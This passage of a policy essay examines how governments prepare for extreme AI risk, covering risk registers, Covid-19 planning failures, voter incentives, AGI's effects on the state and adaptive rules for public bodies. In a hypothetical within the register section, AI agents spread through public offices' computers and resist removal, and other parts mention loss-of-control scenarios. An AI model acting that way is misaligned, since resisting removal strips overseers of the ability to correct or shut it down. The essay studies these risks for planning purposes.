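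AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes catastrophe bonds, whose prices would indicate how likely investors think a disaster is. Investors receive a high yield but lose money if a predefined disaster occurs. If a bond that would lose all its value in the disaster pays 5 percentage points a year more than a safe one, investors probably put the yearly chance of that disaster at 5 per cent or less. This price would be informative, but only about disasters that someone has defined in advance.

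### Where resilience runs out

Resilience depends on having time to recover, and some harms, such as human extinction, leave no time. Jackson deliberately sets extinction aside and writes that his case for resilience is not a case against prevention. Smaller shocks can also recur too quickly for full recovery. A hospital network that needs six weeks to recover from an attack can cope with one attack a year, but with one a month it would never fully recover.

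Spare capacity also costs money every year, and it looks wasteful until someone needs it. In 2006, California began building an emergency reserve that included three mobile hospitals, about 2,400 ventilators and millions of masks. Each quiet year made the reserve look less necessary, and in 2011 the state stopped paying for its upkeep to save about $5.8 million a year, the *Los Angeles Times* and Reveal reported in 2020, when COVID-19 patients needed the ventilators. Fallbacks for AI also depend on people's skills, which fade without practice.

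Governments also tend to prepare for the disaster they have just had. After the attacks of September 2001, airlines fitted reinforced cockpit doors to keep hijackers out. In 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot used such a door to lock out the captain and flew the plane into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. The doors may still have saved lives on balance, but the change that protected against hijackers also removed the crew's means of stopping a pilot who locked himself in.

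General measures are less likely to fail this way. Jackson points out that better biosecurity would help against natural epidemics even if nobody uses AI to make a virus. But a general measure is usually weaker against a particular threat than one designed for it, so a government that knows of a serious specific danger should not rely on general measures alone.

### Slowing down or preparing

Supporters of slowing AI development agree with much of this. *We need all hands on deck to head off AI risks* (Scott, 2026) links slowing the release of increasingly unsafe models with the need to buy time to design safer AI and let regulation catch up. Resilience also takes time to build, so a slowdown would help there too. LawAI proposes a middle course called "radical optionality", in which governments would adopt every policy that improves safety with little harm to innovation, and so preserve their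 ability to make good decisions later. Both sides could accept most of these policies.

People who favour slowing AI development disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor about measures that have serious downsides, partly because they disagree about the facts. Those who favour slowing down think that AI could soon cause irrecoverable harm, against which backup systems would be useless. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is unlikely and fear that the controls needed to stop development would concentrate power and make society more fragile. Someone who changed their mind about how soon irrecoverable harm might come would probably change sides.

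The other part is what a delay would achieve. In the earlier example, advanced AI brings a one-time 5 per cent chance of ruin and then halves a yearly risk of 0.2 per cent. Waiting five years means five more years at the higher yearly risk, so the delay improves the odds of survival only if it cuts the 5 per cent risk to below about 4.5 per cent. That is a modest requirement if researchers use the time to make AI safer. But the risk might not fall even that much if they learn little without building more capable systems, or if less careful developers carry on and take the lead.

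## How governments prepare for unprecedented change

Officials have to decide which dangers get staff and money, whether their government tries to slow AI or prepares for its effects. Many countries base that decision partly on a national risk register, a list of possible emergencies scored by likelihood and harm. Britain has published one since 2008, and Covid-19 tested it severely.

### Inside the British register

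The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026*, published in July, is the public version of a classified assessment. It contains 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios. For each risk, officials write a *reasonable worst-case scenario*, which is the worst plausible version of the event, excluding highly unlikely extremes. They then score it from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood. The impact score reflects the most severe consequences across seven areas, including human welfare, essential services, the economy and the environment.

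The likelihood score reflects the chance that the scenario happens within a fixed period. According to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the period is five years for accidents and natural hazards but two years for malicious acts, because attackers change their methods quickly. The last two columns of the table below convert the scores into yearly chances.

| Score | Chance within the period | Yearly chance, accidents and natural hazards | Yearly chance, malicious acts |
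|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 0.2% | below 0.04% | below 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 0.04–0.2% | 0.1–0.5% |
| 3 | 1–5% | 0.2–1% | 0.5–2.5% |
| 4 | 5–25% | 1–5.6% | 2.5–13.4% |
| 5 | above 25% | above 5.6% | above 13.4% |

The yearly chance of an attack that scores 4 is therefore more than twice that of an accident with the same score. The labels can mislead too. A 4 is "High" in the guide, but the register's term for the same band is "highly unlikely", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*. Both labels are defensible, since a 10 per cent chance is high for a national catastrophe but still means it probably won't happen.

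A pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen, or "disease X", scores 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact, assuming up to half the population falls ill. A cyberattack on the water supply also scores 4 for likelihood but 3 for impact. Infosecurity Magazine reports that an impact score of 3 means up to 200 deaths, up to 400 casualties and a cost of hundreds of millions of pounds.

AI is harder to find in the register because the government classes it as a *chronic* risk, which causes harm over years, rather than an *acute* risk, which is a sudden event. The UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers AI and 25 other chronic risks, which officials assess by a separate method. Departments must also show how chronic risks could worsen acute ones, so AI appears in the register mainly as something that makes cyberattacks faster and easier to launch.

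The government has considered more extreme possibilities elsewhere. In a written answer to Parliament titled *Artificial Intelligence*, the minister Jarvis (2026) mentioned that the technology department keeps a separate AI risk register, which includes scenarios where people lose control of AI. Another minister, Narayan (2026), said in an answer with the same title that the government was preparing for the possibility of very rapid progress. Treating AI as a chronic risk makes sense for gradual effects such as job losses, but it is much less helpful to a local planner who wants a worst case for a sudden crisis like the one in the government's Take-Off scenario.

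### How a risk without a record loses out

The House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) criticised the whole method. The committee heard 85 witnesses, read the classified assessment and found a bias against unlikely but very harmful risks. To see how the bias can arise, suppose someone in government worries about AI agents that spread through public offices' computers and resist removal.

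A government first needs to make one department responsible for the danger. Each department looks for risks in its own policy area, and this one could fall under technology, policing, health or benefits, so every department may leave it to the others.

If a department does take it up, its officials write the worst-case scenario. The committee called this scenario a subjective judgement, somewhere between the most likely outcome and the worst possible one. Past floods limit how wrong officials can be about a river flood, but officials have no record to help them decide what counts as a highly unlikely extreme for the agents. If the distribution of outcomes has a fat tail, even a modest change in the cut-off can make the scenario several times larger.

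Officials then estimate the likelihood, using historical data and models where they have them. For the agents, an official could support neither 10 per cent nor 0.5 per cent with evidence, but the lower figure would probably draw fewer questions from a sceptical reviewer. The score also depends on the period assessed, which in 2019 was two years for every risk. A five-year period is an improvement, but a danger with a 0.5 per cent chance of occurring by 2031 and a 30 per cent chance by 2046 still scores only 2, even if the defences take ten years to build. It isn't clear which period applies, because agents acting on their own fit neither "accident" nor "malicious act" very well.

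The scores also don't show how bad the worst disasters could be. In the 2023 edition, any toll of 1,000 deaths or more fell in the top class. A hazard with a 4 per cent chance of killing 900 people would score 3 for likelihood and 4 for impact, while one with a 0.15 per cent chance of killing 500,000 would score 1 and 5. A manager who multiplies the scores, as is common, gets 12 and 5 and gives priority to the first hazard, even though the expected deaths are 36 for the first and 750 for the second.

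Finally, one lead department has to prepare for the risk. When the committee reported, the Cabinet Office unit that coordinated this work could not formally audit departments' plans. The committee also thought the Treasury discouraged long-term spending on prevention.

The committee wanted the government to rely less on forecasts of separate risks and more on general resilience. It proposed a spending target for resilience and an independent office, headed by a chief risk officer, to audit the government's preparations. In *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (UK Government, 2022), ministers accepted several recommendations, including a new ministerial subcommittee, better training and appropriate funding for local emergency planners. They agreed in principle with stronger checks and preventive spending, but put off a decision on the independent office and set no spending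 target, the two proposals that would have constrained them most.

Officials can fairly argue that a missing entry matters less than it seems. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* explains that the assessment covers a representative range of risks, rather than every risk, so that planners can prepare for common consequences, whatever the cause. This works if the unlisted risk requires much the same response as a listed one, which was only partly true of Covid-19.

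### Covid-19 and the wrong pandemic

The 2017 register gave pandemic influenza and new infectious diseases the same likelihood score, four out of five. For influenza, officials assumed that up to half the population would have symptoms and that between 20,000 and 750,000 people could die. For a new disease, such as a novel coronavirus, they assumed several thousand cases and up to 100 deaths. By January 2023, when the Lords debated the committee's report, Covid-19 had killed about 211,000 people (Parallel Parliament, 2023), more than 2,000 times the upper estimate for a new disease. On the five-point scale officials used in 2019, where each point meant a tenfold increase in impact, that estimate was more than three points too low.

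The low estimate was probably based on past outbreaks. SARS killed 774 people worldwide in 2003 and none in Britain, and MERS had caused only a handful of British cases. Two outbreaks are a tiny sample from a fat-tailed class of events. People with SARS also tended to be visibly ill before they infected others, which made the disease much easier to contain than Covid-19.

Yet officials had rehearsed something similar in February 2016. Exercise Alice simulated a large British outbreak of MERS, also a coronavirus. Questions about quarantine, protective equipment and community testing came up in the exercise and again in 2020. Later in 2016, Exercise Cygnus simulated an influenza pandemic and found that Britain's plans could not cope with a severe one. Karen Reddin, a disaster management lecturer who took part, told the Lords committee that there was a "lack of will" to apply the lessons because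 of the EU referendum and Brexit.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, published in July 2024, found that Britain had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". The government's only pandemic strategy was written in 2011 for influenza. It concentrated on coping with the sick and the dead rather than on stopping the spread, so nobody had built a system to test, trace and isolate people on a large scale. The inquiry also criticised the confusing number of responsible bodies, advisers who shared the same assumptions, and ministers who did not challenge them enough. Planning for a no-deal Brexit had taken staff away from pandemic work, and by June 2020 the government had completed fewer than half of the recommendations from Cygnus.

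The government did best at foresight. It had ranked a pandemic among its most serious risks since 2010, its estimated range of deaths from pandemic influenza included the eventual death toll, and it had rehearsed a coronavirus outbreak. The most damaging failure was probably one of judgement, because officials treated influenza as the only pandemic that needed a full plan and largely assumed that its spread could not be stopped. The government also failed at delivery, and would have failed even in an influenza pandemic, since Exercise Cygnus had shown that its plans were inadequate for one.

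Officials could have prepared better without predicting Covid-19, though they had many other risks to consider and the right warning is easier to pick out in hindsight. South Korea expanded its testing after MERS killed 38 people there in 2015, and used that capacity against a different virus in 2020. In Britain, a plan for common consequences covered full hospitals and absent staff, which influenza and Covid-19 both cause, but it gave planners little reason to ask whether they could contain the disease.

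The government has since broadened its planning. The register now includes disease X, and the UK Health Security Agency's first health security risk assessment covers seven kinds of hazard. The inquiry had also recommended that the government stop relying on single worst-case scenarios, but the 2026 guide still describes one for disease X. In it, half the population falls ill, as in the old influenza scenario, though the guide adds that the true share could be higher or lower.

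### Singapore and the United States

Singapore has separate units that look for new dangers before anyone can estimate how likely or harmful they are. Its defence ministry adopted scenario planning in the late 1980s, after learning about it from Shell, and the Prime Minister's Office opened a scenario unit in 1995. In 2004, a year after SARS killed 33 people in Singapore, the government started a programme called Risk Assessment and Horizon Scanning. *Horizon scanning* is a systematic search for early signs of change in sources such as research papers and news reports. The Centre for Strategic Futures, founded in 2009, now works within the Prime Minister's Office on questions that involve more than one ministry.

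When Covid-19 arrived, Singapore had a new 330-bed centre for infectious diseases and plans shaped by SARS. By the end of 2022 it had recorded about 1,700 Covid deaths, or roughly 300 per million people, about a tenth of the British rate. The foresight units probably deserve only a little of the credit, because the country had learned from SARS what to prepare for and is a small island with few entry points. But the government was badly unprepared for outbreaks in the crowded dormitories that housed 323,000 migrant workers, about 47 per cent of whom had caught the virus by December 2020. Every ministry concerned already knew about the dormitories, so officials could have identified the risk without horizon scanning by asking what an epidemic would do there.

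In the United States, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 requires the Department of Homeland Security to assess threats over the next 30 years that could seriously set back or end human civilisation. The department must also plan how to meet people's basic needs in such a catastrophe and test the plan in an exercise.

RAND published the first assessment under the act in October 2024. Its researchers studied nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, asteroids, supervolcanoes and AI. They judged that overall catastrophic risk had been rising and would probably keep rising over the next decade. They thought AI could destabilise governments, economies and infrastructure, and might even leave humans without control over their future, but that the uncertainty was very large. They recommended research to reduce uncertainty where possible, and planning methods that can handle the rest.

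The act's 30-year horizon solves one problem with the British register, which looks only five years ahead. AGI could easily arrive later than that and still need preparation now. But the act requires a new assessment only every ten years, and one written in 2014 would have come before AlphaGo and any large language model. For AI, a short annual update would probably be more useful than a thorough report every decade.

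### What voters reward

Even when a government has a good assessment, politicians must be willing to spend money on acting on it. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared disaster spending with presidential election results in more than 3,000 American counties from 1988 to 2004. The president's party gained votes where the government had spent more on disaster relief, but spending on preparedness had no measurable effect on the vote. Yet the paper estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about 15 dollars of future damage. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of 3.05 billion dollars a year on relief and 195 million on preparedness, a ratio of almost 16 to 1.

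The 15-dollar estimate may be too high. A 2005 study by the National Institute of Building Sciences used a different method and found that each dollar of federal mitigation grants saved about 4 dollars. Even 4 to 1 would be a very good return, but voters did not seem to reward it.

Voters may favour relief over preparation because they are short-sighted, or because they can see a relief payment but cannot easily tell a useful flood barrier from a wasteful one until a flood comes. Preparations for AI are even harder to judge, because the changes it brings may not recur as floods do. A minister who prepares for a disaster with a 1 per cent chance of happening each year has about a 4 per cent chance of seeing the preparations used within a four-year term. Singapore's leaders are under less pressure to show results within one term, since the same party has governed since 1959.

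British examples show how quickly political attention moves on. In July 2026, five months after Parliament heard about the AI risk register of the technology department (DSIT), the government was breaking up DSIT. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, a comment for the Institute for Government think tank, Dunlop called the break-up short-termism. Kendall (2026), a former minister, argued in *Prepare or decline* that AI should be at the centre of the government's ten-year plan and complained that it had not been a top priority. The Productivity Institute's *Old Challenge in the New Era* (2025) lists twelve capabilities that the state needs to benefit from AI, such as managing risk and being an "intelligent customer", and warns that politics often favours short-term wins over investing in such capabilities.

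Legal duties are one way to protect preparedness from the electoral cycle, because if the work stops, a minister has to explain why. The independent office the Lords committee proposed would have had a similar effect.

### How AGI could strengthen or hollow out the state

Risk registers treat AI mostly as something that affects the country, but it could also change the government itself. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) examines this possibility using the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's argument that free societies survive in a "narrow corridor" where the state and society balance each other. Outside the corridor, the state becomes either a "despotic Leviathan", which is too powerful, or an "absent Leviathan", which is too weak to govern.

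AGI could strengthen or weaken a state's control over its people. A government could use it to watch everyone and enforce every rule, which was once prohibitively expensive. Or companies and other groups could use AGI so much better than the state that people stop relying on public institutions or obeying them.

Bullock and colleagues trace the effects of AI on government at three levels. At the level of individual decisions, a benefits officer with discretion may treat similar claimants differently, but may also notice an unusual case or refuse an improper order. Automation reduces the inconsistency but removes the person who could refuse. At the level of the organisation, power moves from officials who deal with the public to the people who design and run the system. At the level of democracy, a ministry could use AI to understand 100,000 replies to a consultation, but a lobby group could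 also use it to fabricate 90,000 of those replies.

The corridor metaphor is useful because a remedy for one danger can increase the other, although nobody can measure how close a country is to the corridor's edges. A government that bans AGI from its own offices limits surveillance, but may be unable to investigate fraud by people who use AGI. Bullock and colleagues therefore recommend that governments use AGI with technical safeguards, including tools that protect privacy, and keep meaningful human oversight.

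There are reasons to expect governments to adopt AI slowly. In one field trial, a model identified fraudulent firms for a tax department, and inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist. The department still acted late and inconsistently because it had no clear process for following up. *The Scaling State*, by the think tank Re:State, describes a similar problem in Britain, where governments have published digital strategies "like clockwork" but struggled to get results. If the state adopts AI more slowly than companies and criminals do, it will fall behind them even if nobody chooses that outcome.

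UK ministers have had several years of advice on preparing for AI. In 2023 the Institute for Government called for resilience and readiness in at least five areas, including misinformation. It warned that people might come to depend on large technology companies, rather than government, to verify information, which would be a step towards the absent Leviathan. It recommended teaching people of all ages to evaluate AI-generated content. *Five ways the government needs to be ready for AI disruption*, published by the Institute in December 2026, advised Andy Burnham's government on handling the risks of AI.

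### Adaptive rules inside public bodies

A public body that wants to use AI has to set rules before it knows how the technology will develop. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, starts from what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evidence dilemma": a government that acts early may choose the wrong measures, and one that waits may allow serious harm. Xavier proposes rules that remain usable whether AI progress slows, continues or accelerates. A public body would:

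- monitor what AI models can do, including how long they can work on their own;
- classify each use by the type of risk, the sensitivity of the service and how easily staff can reverse an error;
- set triggers that automatically tighten controls or suspend a use;
- combine several safeguards, because any one may fail;
- redesign the work around the model, with training, named responsibilities and the power to override it;
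- review everything on a fixed cycle, such as every three or six months.

A benefits office could set its checks on AI according to how easily mistakes can be undone. It may use the same model to summarise a claimant's letter and to stop a claimant's payments. Staff can correct a bad summary in a minute, but a family left without money may lose its home before an appeal succeeds. The office could approve the first use after a quick check and require a person to decide whether to stop payments.

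Xavier acknowledges that nobody has tested the framework. The review cycle looks reasonable for current rates of change, though six months is rather long. At its recent pace, METR's time horizon would grow about 1.6-fold between quarterly reviews and 2.7-fold between half-yearly ones. An office can partly avoid this problem by checking updates before accepting them. Monitoring is harder, because a small council cannot employ people to evaluate AI models. It would need a central team to do that and share the results.

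### When the government depends on AI

Unlike the Environment Agency, which does not need the sea to do its job, a benefits office that runs on AI depends on the technology whose risks it is planning for. This makes several of the usual precautions harder to use.

Suppose an office receives 100,000 claims a month, its AI system handles most of them, and the remaining staff could process 15,000 by hand. If a rule triggers a two-month suspension of the system, 170,000 claims pile up. If the office can then process 110,000 a month, clearing the backlog takes another 17 months. With enough trained staff to process 50,000 claims a month by hand, the backlog would have been 100,000 and taken ten months to clear. Managers who expect a long backlog will be reluctant to let the rule take effect, so keeping trained staff helps make the rule credible.

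The people responding to a failure may also depend on the system that failed. A ministry might use the same model to process claims, monitor its network and draft emergency instructions. A fault in that model would damage both the claims service and the ministry's response.

A government that depends on a supplier is also poorly placed to regulate it. If suspending a model would stop pension payments, the supplier knows that ministers will hesitate. The University of Exeter's *Plan to reform institutions vital to UK's AI ambitions, expert says* reports on a book by Alan Brown, a specialist in digital innovation. Brown wants the government to combine departments' demand and use a wider range of suppliers, as it did successfully in earlier digital reforms. That should improve the government's bargaining position, as long as it can move work between suppliers.

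Dependence can also change how a government applies the law without any decision by Parliament or a minister. If an updated model applies "reasonable excuse" a little more strictly, thousands of people may lose a payment. Xavier insists that public bodies cannot shift responsibility for such results to vendors. To meet that standard, an office would have to test each new version on old cases and compare the decisions before using it.

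### Speed and accountability

Governments need to act quickly in some emergencies. An epidemic that doubles every three days grows about fivefold in a week, so a week of consultation can lead to many deaths. Officials facing something new also need discretion, because rules written in advance cannot cover every detail.

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can go wrong when a government acts quickly without adequate checks. From 2015 to 2019, the government averaged benefit claimants' yearly incomes across the year, compared the result with what they had reported each fortnight, and demanded repayment of the difference. This made people with irregular work look as though they had hidden income. The method was unlawful, and the government used it to claim about 1.76 billion Australian dollars from some 433,000 people. Robodebt used simple arithmetic, not AI, but automation removed the officials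 who had previously checked such cases, so one legal error affected hundreds of thousands of people.

Emergency laws are meant to let governments act quickly while limiting abuse of power. Under Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can make emergency regulations almost at once. The regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. In 2020 the government responded to Covid-19 using the Public Health Act 1984 and the new Coronavirus Act rather than the 2004 act. It had time to pass a new law, so the choice was defensible, but strict limits on one power achieve little if ministers can use another. The UK Government (2026) has asked for views on a forthcoming review of the 2004 act. The review would be a good opportunity to decide who may disconnect an AI system in an emergency, and for how long.

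Adaptive rules also make the law less predictable. If an office changes its rules whenever an indicator passes a threshold, two people with identical claims may get different answers because they applied a month apart. Publishing the triggers and their consequences in advance reduces this problem, since people can see what might change and when. It doesn't help with dangers that nobody listed, and officials need discretion most when they face those.

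A reasonable compromise is to give officials more freedom to pause a system than to act against a person. An official might be allowed to suspend a model for 30 days on suspicion alone, if they record their reasons and someone outside the department reviews them. Stopping a claimant's benefit would still require a published rule, a named official and a right of appeal. But if the office cannot pay claims without the model, suspending it also harms claimants, so the official needs a way to keep the payments going.
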